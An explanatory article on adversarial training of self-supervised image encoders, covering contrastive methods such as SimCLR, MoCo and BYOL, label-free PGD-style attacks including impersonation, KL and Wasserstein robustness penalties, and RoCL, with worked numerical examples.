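# Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Encoders: Instance-Wise and Batch Attacks

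## Encoders, contrastive learning and adversarial training

Adversarial training of self-supervised encoders aims to make neural networks that learn from unlabelled data resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. An encoder maps an input, such as a photograph, to a vector of numbers called a representation, which other models then use as their input. A change too slight for a person to notice can move the vector a long way, and the error carries over to every model that uses it. Adversarial training generates such changes and adjusts the encoder to reduce the harm they do. Some methods use instance-wise attacks, which perturb one image at a time to raise that image's loss, while others use batch attacks, which perturb all the images in a batch jointly. Most of the experiments use image encoders.

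### Encoders and linear probes

Encoders are appealing because they can be reused. Training a large one takes a lot of data and computing, but adding a classifier to a trained encoder takes only a modest number of labelled examples. Self-supervised learning also removes the need for labels when training the encoder. The encoder instead learns from a "pretext task" that comes from the data itself, such as recognising that two crops belong to the same picture. The task matters only because solving it tends to produce useful representations.

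Researchers usually test an encoder's usefulness with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a single linear classifier on its representations with labels, and report the classifier's accuracy on test images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) reported 76.5% on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. This matched a standard network, ResNet-50, trained on the labels from the start. A linear probe can understate what an encoder's representations contain because it finds only what a linear function can extract. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy at recognising speech sounds from 64.6% to 72.5%.

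### Contrastive learning

Chen and colleagues' SimCLR starts from a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by cropping a random patch, distorting its colours and blurring it. The colour distortion matters because two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so with cropping alone a network may match them by colour and learn little about content. The encoder turns each view into a representation $h$ of 2,048 numbers, and a small second network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers. After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder, because Chen and colleagues found that $h$ is a better representation when the loss is computed from $z$ instead of directly from $h$. The classifiers that need protection therefore receive $h$, although the contrastive loss is a function of $z$.

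For a view $i$ and its partner $j$ from the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. The sum runs over all $2N$ views in the batch except $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ is positive. The partner $j$ is the positive, and the other $2(N-1)$ views are the negatives. The full training loss averages this quantity over every positive pair, in both orders. Chen and colleagues named the loss NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross entropy.

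The loss works like a multiple-choice question in which the encoder must pick a view's partner out of $2N-1$ candidates. If the encoder gave every image the same vector, all candidates would tie and the loss would stay at $\ln(2N-1)$, about 6.2 for a batch of 256, so the negatives steer training away from that useless solution. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity. At $\tau = 0.07$, a common value, a candidate whose cosine similarity is higher by 0.1 weighs about four times as much in the sum, so the most similar negatives dominate.

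Van den Oord and colleagues introduced the general form of this loss, InfoNCE, before SimCLR. It is the loss of identifying one positive among $N$ samples, with any positive-valued score in place of $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/\tau)$. They showed that $\log N$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two items in a pair, which measures how much knowing one narrows down the other. The bound tightens as $N$ grows. NT-Xent is InfoNCE with cosine similarity, a temperature and negatives from the same batch.

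All this favours having many negatives, which SimCLR gets from very large batches. A batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 negatives per pair but requires a lot of hardware. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which stores negatives instead. It keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches, adding the newest batch at each step and dropping the oldest, so the number of negatives doesn't depend on the batch size. Stored vectors become outdated as the encoder changes, so MoCo computes them with a second encoder that changes more slowly. Its weights $\theta_k$ follow the main encoder's weights $\theta_q$ by the rule $\theta_k \leftarrow m\theta_k + (1-m)\theta_q$, with $m = 0.999$. An attack on the current batch can change the negatives in SimCLR, but not those already in MoCo's queue.

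Other methods use no negatives. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, in which an "online" network takes one view and predicts, through extra predictor layers, the output of a "target" network on the other view. Gradients update only the online network, and the target's weights are a moving average of the online weights. A constant output would solve this task perfectly, but training does not collapse to one, and BYOL reached 74.3% on ImageNet with a linear probe on a ResNet-50. Grill and colleagues suspected that the predictor and the moving average together prevent the collapse. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that the moving average is not needed. Their method, SimSiam, runs both views through the same encoder and keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient, which treats the output for one view as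 a constant when computing the update. Removing the stop-gradient cut probe accuracy from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance, and removing the predictor also gave 0.1%.

An attacker can increase a loss with negatives in two ways, by pushing a view away from its partner or by pulling it towards other images. BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives, so the attacker can only do the first.

### Adversarial examples

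An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the alteration, normally by capping how much each pixel value may change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified a per-pixel cap on the grounds that storing images with 8 bits per value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer because of them. Later work commonly allows larger changes. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

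That so little can do so much is partly a matter of dimension. Take a linear model with $n$ weights of average size $m$. Moving every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 input values. Each change is invisible, but they all add up in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on it:

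$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the training loss. One gradient computation yields the attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. Training on a mix of clean and attacked digits cut that figure to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), since random changes mostly cancel out.

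Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ clips every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value after each step. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different points with nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

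A fixed step size and a badly scaled loss can still make PGD miss successful attacks. Researchers therefore check robustness claims with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It combines two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and an attack that uses no gradients. Of more than 50 models from 35 papers, all but two had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than the original papers reported, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

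### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues wrote defence and attack as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ of each image within the budget, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this worst case has a low loss. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximisation, and the network is then trained on the attacked images as usual. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a low loss would be a guarantee against every attack within the budget. Because PGD is only approximate, a low loss is evidence of robustness but not a guarantee. Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as normal training because each step needs several extra gradient computations.

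Robustness costs ordinary accuracy as well. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies about 87% of clean images correctly but only about 47% under a 20-step PGD attack, while networks that train normally exceed 95% on clean images and fall to almost nothing under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the exchange into an explicit setting. They split the error under attack into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

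$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction on the clean image and $f(x')$ its prediction on the attacked one. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change of answer under attack, with weight $1/\lambda$. As Zhang and colleagues raised that weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Most of the robustness gain came by a weight of 1, where accuracy under PGD was 44.7% and clean accuracy had fallen about four points. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 added about six points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about another five. On handwritten digits, an easier problem, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point.

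The second term does not contain $y$, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. It compares the network's output at $x'$ with its output at $x$. At $x' = x$ the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the attack from a tiny random displacement. Any attack that pushes an output away from its own clean value needs the same precaution, with or without labels.

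### The missing label

FGSM and PGD, as written above, raise the loss on the correct label $y$. Self-supervised training has no labels or classes, so $y$ is undefined and these attacks do not apply. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) starts from this problem.

Without labels, an attack on a self-supervised encoder needs a substitute target. It can use the identity of the image, raising the contrastive loss until a view no longer matches its partner. It can also use the clean representation, pushing the new representation as far from it as the perturbation budget allows. Neither is a perfect substitute for a label. Contrastive learning treats photographs of two different dogs as negatives, so a perturbation that makes one dog resemble the other counts as a success even though it would not hurt a classifier of dogs and cats. How well the label-free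 attack predicts the labelled one has to be tested by experiment.

Self-supervised encoders are usually evaluated with labels, even though they are trained without them. The standard procedure freezes the encoder, trains a linear probe on it, and then runs a labelled attack such as PGD through the probe and encoder together. The probe can be trained on clean or attacked images, and this choice affects the score, so two robust accuracies are comparable only if their probes were trained the same way.

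### A public encoder and a private classifier

The main reason to harden the encoder itself, rather than leave the classifier's owner to run adversarial training on the whole system, is that many applications use encoders that anyone can download. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) describes this threat as an impersonation attack. The attacker has the encoder's weights and can compute its gradients, but never queries the private classifier on top. They choose a target image from the class they want to imitate, then perturb their own image, within the budget, until its representation is close to the target's. In one demonstration, a linear probe on MoCo v2 (a later version of MoCo) classified perturbed photographs of cats as dogs.

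The attack works because a classifier that receives only representations cannot separate two inputs with the same representation, even if the classifier is kept secret or trained more carefully. If the representations are only close, the outcome depends on the classifier's decision boundaries, so an attacker who does not know them will sometimes fail. Still, one perturbed image may fool many systems without the attacker knowing which ones. The publisher of an encoder also cannot know what tasks it will serve, and this is the strongest argument for a defence that does not depend on any particular set of labels.

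### Origins

The idea of attacking without labels came from semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels. To improve accuracy on ordinary data, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, searched for the small perturbation that most changes a model's own predictions and trained the model to resist it. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used a similar loss to improve robustness, with a multi-step PGD attack in place of the single-step approximation. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, they reached 54.1% accuracy under attack, against 32.5% from the labelled images alone and 55.5% when every image had its label. Both methods still needed a classifier, and so some labels. In 2020 other researchers added adversarial perturbations to pre-training on pretext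 tasks such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, though Kim and colleagues did not count that work as fully label-free. Three methods published the same year, RoCL (Kim and colleagues), CLAE (Ho and Vasconcelos) and ACL (Jiang and colleagues), attacked the contrastive loss itself. Qi and Shah (2022), in the survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, classify all three as instance-wise perturbation, whereas Petrov and Kwiatkowska count CLAE as an attack on whole batches and place variants of ACL in both categories.

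## Attacks that maximise the distance between representations

The simplest attack without labels perturbs an image to move its representation as far as possible from the original. The attacker needs an encoder $f$ with computable gradients, a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and a measure $d$ of how far apart two representations are. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call $d$ a divergence and require only that it is never negative and equals zero exactly when the two representations are identical. Ordinary distance qualifies, as do measures such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value can change when its arguments are swapped.

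### Unsupervised FGSM and PGD

Petrov and Kwiatkowska keep the update rules of FGSM and PGD and put $d$ in place of the classification loss. The one-step version, U-FGSM, is

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} \, d(f(x'), f(x))\,\big|_{x' = x + \eta}\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\eta$ is a tiny displacement and $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The clean representation $f(x)$ has to stay constant in the differentiation. For a linear encoder, the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(x+\eta)$ is the same wherever $x$ lies, so a gradient through both terms would be zero.

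The multi-step version, U-PGD, runs as follows:

1. Compute $f(x)$ and store it.
2. Add uniform random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel, and clip. This gives $\hat{x}_0$.
3. Compute the gradient of $d(f(\hat{x}_u), f(x))$ with respect to the current image $\hat{x}_u$.
4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Bring every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and clip again.
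6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times.

The targeted form picks another image $x_j$ and moves the representation towards $f(x_j)$, so the step changes sign:

$$\hat{x}_{u+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\hat{x}_u - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\hat{x}_u} d(f(\hat{x}_u), f(x_j))\right)\right]\right)$$

This is the impersonation attack that gave images of cats representations like those of dogs. Its one-step form needs no $\eta$, because two different images normally have different representations, so the gradient is not zero.

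Petrov and Kwiatkowska ran the untargeted attack on six self-supervised encoders that had no adversarial training, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and steps of 0.001. After 50 steps, all six encoders had moved the typical image's representation farther than the distance between 99.9% of random pairs of photographs. After five steps, that percentage ranged from 14% to 81% across the encoders, so apparent differences between encoders under a short attack can disappear under a longer one.

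### Why the attack needs a random start

As with the second term of TRADES, the gradient is zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start slightly away from it. A small example shows what a random start changes. Take an encoder with two inputs and two outputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = (3x_1 + x_2, \; x_2)$, the input $x = (0.5, 0.5)$, a budget of 0.1 and squared Euclidean distance. For a perturbation $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$, the representation moves by $(3\delta_1 + \delta_2, \; \delta_2)$, and the gradient of the squared distance is

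$$(18\delta_1 + 6\delta_2, \;\; 6\delta_1 + 4\delta_2)$$

At $\delta = (0, 0)$ both entries of the gradient are zero. At $\delta = (0.01, 0.01)$ the gradient is $(0.24, 0.10)$. Both entries are positive, so a step of 0.1 takes the input to $(0.6, 0.6)$. This moves the representation from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(2.4, 0.6)$, a squared distance of 0.17. No other point within the budget gives a larger distance.

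An unlucky start gives a worse result. At $\delta = (0.005, -0.01)$ the gradient is $(0.03, -0.01)$, so the single step ends at $(0.6, 0.4)$, where the squared distance is only 0.05. U-PGD recovers by taking more steps. The gradient at $(0.6, 0.4)$ is $(1.2, 0.2)$, so four more steps of 0.05 raise the second input and reach $(0.6, 0.6)$.

Miyato and colleagues solved the same problem in virtual adversarial training with a second-order approximation. Near the clean input, $d$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $r$ is the perturbation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Under this approximation, the $r$ of a given Euclidean length that maximises $d$ points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. The gradient at a tiny random displacement is approximately $H$ times that displacement, and repeated multiplication by $H$ turns almost any starting direction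 towards that eigenvector. In the example above, the direction $(0, 1)$ becomes $(0.83, 0.55)$ after one multiplication and $(0.93, 0.37)$ after two, and the eigenvector is $(0.94, 0.35)$. Miyato and colleagues found that one multiplication was enough for good results.

### Which distance

Squared and plain Euclidean distance produce the same attack whenever the update uses only the gradient's sign, since one gradient is a positive multiple of the other. They differ as training penalties because the squared distance gives the largest gradients to the representations that have moved farthest.

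Cosine distance ignores length, so the distance between $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ is zero. This suits contrastive losses, which compare only directions, but a classifier on top of the encoder may respond to length. Petrov and Kwiatkowska checked whether using Euclidean distance had made their results look too good. After a 50-step attack, the cosine similarity between attacked and clean representations was 0.15 for ordinary MoCo v2 and 0.59 after fine-tuning on untargeted attacks. The check is partial because the attack still maximised Euclidean distance.

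KL divergence and Wasserstein distance compare probability distributions, so they apply to encoders that output a distribution instead of a point. Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving the probability mass of one distribution onto the other. For two Gaussians with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad W_2^2 = \|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2$$

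KL therefore measures the shift relative to the encoder's standard deviation $\sigma$. A shift of 1 gives a KL of 0.5 when $\sigma = 1$ and 50 when $\sigma = 0.1$, while the squared Wasserstein distance is 1 in both cases.

### Distances between predictions

Virtual adversarial training applies KL to a classifier's predictions $p(y|x)$, not to a representation. Its objective is

$$\ell(\text{labelled data}) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\hat\theta}(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x + r)\right) \right]$$

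where $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that receives no gradient. The current prediction acts as a "virtual" label. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, Miyato and colleagues reached an error of 14.9% on clean images, against 18.6% with random perturbations of the same size.

Uesato and colleagues' online-target variant of unsupervised adversarial training keeps this objective but uses a per-pixel budget and ten PGD steps. It beat virtual adversarial training, adapted to the same budget, by 6.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They reached 54.1% with 4,000 labels by adding a term that trains on labels guessed by an ordinary classifier.

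One implementation note from Uesato and colleagues matters for any distance attack. If the random start raises the probability of the predicted class, the gradient of the KL raises it further, and the attack makes the classifier more confident instead of changing its answer. They therefore treated the predicted class as the true label and ran an ordinary PGD attack against it, keeping the KL for the training loss. Petrov and Kwiatkowska classify the method as U-PGD with KL, which matches its objective but not its code.

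The target prediction comes from a frozen copy of the network. When gradients flowed into the target as well, the network learned to predict all classes with equal probability on unlabelled images, and test accuracy stayed near chance. Training on a distance penalty alone favours a constant output like this, which no attack can change but which is useless for classification. SimSiam collapses in a similar way without its stop-gradient.

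### Smooth encoders for variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps an image to a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector $z$, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from a sample of $z$. The training objective favours accurate reconstruction and keeps the Gaussian close to a fixed prior. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, traced the fragility of VAE representations to this objective, which constrains the encoder only at the training images, so the encoder's output between them depends largely on its initial weights.

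Their remedy is an attack on the latent distribution $q(z|x)$. PGD searches for the nearby image

$$x' = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} W\left(q(z|x), \, q(z|x + \delta)\right)$$

and training adds a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The attacked image never enters the reconstruction term, so the decoder's gradient is the same as in an ordinary VAE.

Cemgil and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained linear classifiers, without adversarial training, for 17 attributes of the faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Under PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts, every classifier on the ordinary VAE had 0% accuracy. With the smooth encoder, robust accuracy ranged from 86.5% for baldness to 0.6% for lipstick, and clean accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the VAE's.

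The high scores can be misleading. Only about 2% of the people in CelebA are bald, so a classifier that always answers "no" scores about 98%, attacked or not. The three most evenly split attributes (smiling, gender and lipstick) all scored near 1% under attack. The smooth encoder is clearly harder to move than the VAE, whose classifiers failed even on the imbalanced attributes, but the average overstates how well it protects a balanced task.

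Much of the same group later tried to avoid the computation the attack requires. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) decode a latent vector into an image, encode that image again, and penalise the difference between the new vector and the original. This gave some robustness without attacks during training, but no formal guarantee. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) returned to adversarial training of the encoder, with the aim of improving both image generation and robustness.

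### A bound for tasks not yet known

None of these methods shows that a small distance between representations protects a classifier that nobody has trained yet. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, supply such an argument. They begin with a flaw in Euclidean penalties. If an encoder divides all its representations by ten, every distance shrinks tenfold, and the classifier can multiply its weights by ten and make the same mistakes as before. Their encoder therefore outputs a Gaussian $p_\theta(z|x)$, and they add this penalty to any self-supervised loss:

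$$R = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(z|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(z|x')\right) \right]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of images within the budget. Dividing the mean and the spread by the same factor leaves the KL unchanged, so the encoder cannot lower it by scaling both down. FARE, a 2024 method for fine-tuning large pre-trained image encoders, avoids the problem by measuring the distance to a frozen encoder's representation.

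If a classifier's loss on any sample $z$ lies between 0 and $M$, then for any task

$$\text{adversarial loss} \le \text{clean loss} + \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{R}$$

If a quantity lies between 0 and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $M$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality shows that this distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. $R$ does not depend on labels, so the encoder's publisher can reduce it before anyone chooses a task.

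With $M = 3$, a penalty of $R = 0.02$ adds at most 0.3 to the loss. A penalty of 0.5 adds at most 1.5, which is a weak bound because guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. PGD also only approximates the maximum in $R$, so the trained network has no robustness certificate.

The same penalty accounts for some loss of clean accuracy. Suppose that two images of different classes lie between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ apart in Euclidean distance. Neither is within $\epsilon$ of the other, but their midpoint is within $\epsilon$ of both. The penalty pulls both images' representations towards that of the midpoint, and therefore towards each other, so the classifier may no longer separate them.

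Nguyen and colleagues compared their KL method with RoCL, which attacks the contrastive loss, using SimCLR. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the KL method had a robust accuracy of 42.6% and a clean accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 40.3% and 83.7% for RoCL. On ImageNet at 2/255, robust accuracy was 25.7% for the KL method and 23.2% for RoCL. Both methods did much better than supervised adversarial training when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images for the classifier, robust accuracy was 37.6% for the KL method and 34.4% for RoCL, compared with 15.3% for supervised adversarial training on the same images.

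The comparison with RoCL does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because Nguyen and colleagues also added the attacked images to the contrastive loss as extra positives. They tested only with PGD. Their encoder also samples $z$ at random, which can make gradient attacks look weaker than they are unless the attacker averages over many samples.

### One scheme for all the attacks

Nothing in the update rules requires $d$ to be a distance. Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace it with any differentiable loss $\mathcal{L}$ that depends on the encoder, the clean image and the current attacked image:

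$$\hat{x}_{u+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\hat{x}_u + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\hat{x}_u} \mathcal{L}(f, x, \hat{x}_u)\right)\right]\right)$$

Ordinary PGD maximises cross-entropy on the true label, untargeted U-PGD maximises $d(f(\hat{x}_u), f(x))$, and targeted U-PGD maximises $-d(f(\hat{x}_u), f(x_j))$. A batch attack uses one loss for a whole batch and takes its gradient with respect to all the images together. An instance-wise attack is a batch attack with a batch size of one. Contrastive attacks, including AdvCL (Fan et al., 2021), fit the same scheme.

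| Method | Loss that the attack raises | What the attack perturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | KL between class predictions | One image |
| Unsupervised adversarial training, online targets | KL between class predictions (in the code, loss on the predicted class) | One image |
| Smooth encoders | Wasserstein distance between latent Gaussians | One image |
| Task-agnostic regulariser | KL between latent Gaussians | One image |
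| RoCL | Contrastive loss of one view | One image |
| ACL, one attacked view | NT-Xent | One image |
| ACL, two attacked views | NT-Xent | A batch |
| CLAE | Contrastive loss summed over the batch, in one step | A batch |
| AdvCL | Contrastive loss over several views, one of them a high-frequency copy | A batch |

An attack can produce useful training examples without using the training loss. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska fine-tuned MoCo v2, they kept its contrastive loss and added the attacked images as extra views. Fine-tuning made the encoder more robust with each of their distance attacks and with a contrastive attack.

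### Where the other images lie

An untargeted distance attack uses only the image's own representation. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that an image of another class sits at the input $(0.6, 0.3)$, with the representation $(2.1, 0.3)$, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearer clean representation. The strongest distance attack ends at $(2.4, 0.6)$, which is 0.41 from the image's own clean representation and 0.42 from the other image's, so the predicted class does not change. The weaker perturbation ends at $(2.2, 0.4)$, which is 0.22 from the image's own clean representation and 0.14 from the other image's, so the predicted class changes. One step of targeted U-FGSM towards the other image finds this weaker perturbation.

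In real encoders, too, an attack can move a representation far without bringing it close to many other images. On ordinary MoCo v2, ten steps of the untargeted attack moved the typical representation farther than the distance between 99% of random pairs. Yet after 25 steps, on average only 0.25% of the other images were closer to the attacked representation than the image's own clean representation was. Even so, the nearest neighbour was a different image in all 1,000 cases tested. The attack therefore does cause confusion, but mostly by moving representations into regions far from nearly all images.

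A classifier's response to such a region depends on its decision boundaries, which the attack does not use, and the longest move may even take the representation deeper into the image's own class. A targeted attack uses one other image, which the attacker has to choose. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's training, the target is the next image in the batch, which may belong to the same class. A contrastive loss includes all the negatives at once, and its gradient gives more weight to those most easily confused with the image under attack.

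## Instance-wise attacks on the contrastive loss

In Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), Kim and colleagues attack the contrastive loss. The attack changes the pixels of one view of an image, within the perturbation budget, so that its representation becomes less similar to that of the other view and more similar to those of other images. The encoder then trains on the altered view as an extra positive, which pulls its representation back towards those of the clean views of the same image.

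### How the attack works

RoCL's version of the contrastive loss allows a view to have several positives. For a view $x$ with a set $P$ of positives and a set $N$ of negatives, it is

$$L_{con}(x; P, N) = -\log \frac{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_x, z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_x, z_p)/\tau} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_x, z_n)/\tau}}$$

where the vectors $z$ come from the projection head. With a single positive it has the same form as NT-Xent. The attack on one image runs as follows:

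1. Alter the image at random in two ways, giving the views $v$ and $v'$.
2. Compute the vectors of $v'$ and of the other images in the batch, and hold them fixed.
3. Run PGD on the pixels of $v$ to raise $L_{con}(v; \{v'\}, N)$.

Kim and colleagues used seven steps of 0.007 and limited the change to each pixel to 8/255, or about 0.031, so a pixel can reach the limit in five steps. The attack starts from a randomly augmented view, so the perturbation for a given image differs in every epoch.

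The attack changes only the pixels of $v$. Attacking image 1 can move it towards image 2 but leaves image 2 fixed, and image 1 is clean again when the procedure attacks image 2. Each image therefore gets a perturbation that raises its own loss, regardless of how that perturbation affects the other losses in which the image is a negative. The one-sided variant of ACL also attacks only one view.

Qi and Shah call such attacks memory-free, because each perturbation is used for one weight update and then discarded. They contrast these attacks with methods such as AdCo, which leaves the images unchanged and adjusts the stored negative vectors to raise the loss. AdCo makes the pretext task harder to improve accuracy on clean images.

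### Three images on a circle

A small example shows how the other images affect the attack. Suppose an encoder places three images on the unit circle at 0, 60 and 180 degrees, both clean views of each image land on the same point, and the temperature is 0.5. The attack perturbs one view of image 1, while the other view stays at 0 degrees. Each of the other images counts as one negative. The table gives the exponential term that each fixed view adds to the denominator of the loss, and then the loss.

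| Position of the attacked view | Partner | Image 2 | Image 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at 0 degrees | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0.14 | 0.327 |
| 10 degrees towards image 2 | 7.17 | 3.62 | 0.14 | 0.421 |
| 30 degrees towards image 2 | 5.65 | 5.65 | 0.18 | 0.709 |
| 10 degrees away from image 2 | 7.17 | 1.98 | 0.14 | 0.259 |
| 40 degrees away from image 2 | 4.63 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.182 |

An untargeted distance attack scores the two 10-degree turns equally, since both move the view equally far from its clean position. The contrastive loss rises for the turn toward image 2 and falls for the turn away from it. Even a 40-degree turn away from image 2 lowers the loss, because the view's similarity to image 2 falls faster than its similarity to its partner. Turning the view more than 30 degrees toward image 2 makes image 2 its closest match, so the encoder confuses the two images.

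The contrastive attack also needs no random start, because the loss at the clean position already rises towards image 2, at a rate of $\frac{1}{0.5} \times 0.265 \times \sin 60° \approx 0.46$ per radian, where 0.265 is image 2's share of the denominator. Image 3 adds nothing to the slope because it lies exactly opposite the clean position. The BYOL and SimSiam losses don't include image 2, so an attacker who wants a direction towards another image has to choose a target image.

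### Training on the attacked view

Write $v^{adv}$ for the result of the attack. RoCL minimises

$$L_{con}(v; \{v', v^{adv}\}, N) + \lambda \, L_{con}(v^{adv}; \{v'\}, N)$$

with $\lambda = 1/256$. The first term treats the attacked view as a second positive for the clean view. The second term asks for the attacked view itself to match the other clean view.

The first term rises little when the attack succeeds, because it adds the two positives together inside the logarithm and the clean one makes up for much of the attacked one's failure. In the circle example, the clean partner sits at 0 degrees. Moving the attacked view from 10 degrees to 60 degrees, where image 2 sits, raises the first term only from 0.179 to 0.249. The second term has no such compensation and rises from 0.421 to 1.349, but after multiplication by 1/256 this adds less than 0.004 to the total, against 0.070 from the first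 term.

In shorter runs of 500 epochs, Kim and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1/512 to 1/16. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 38.1% with 1/256 and fell to 35.1% with 1/16. The second term still matters despite its small weight. When its positive was $v$, the view where the attack started, instead of $v'$, robust accuracy dropped from 36.7% to 30.0%. Of the three batch sizes tested, 512 gave the best robust accuracy and 1,024 the worst, whereas SimCLR benefits from larger batches.

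Training a small network on 32-by-32-pixel images for the full 1,000 epochs took about 42 hours on two graphics cards. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) still lists the computation needed to generate attacks as one of the main obstacles to robust self-supervised learning.

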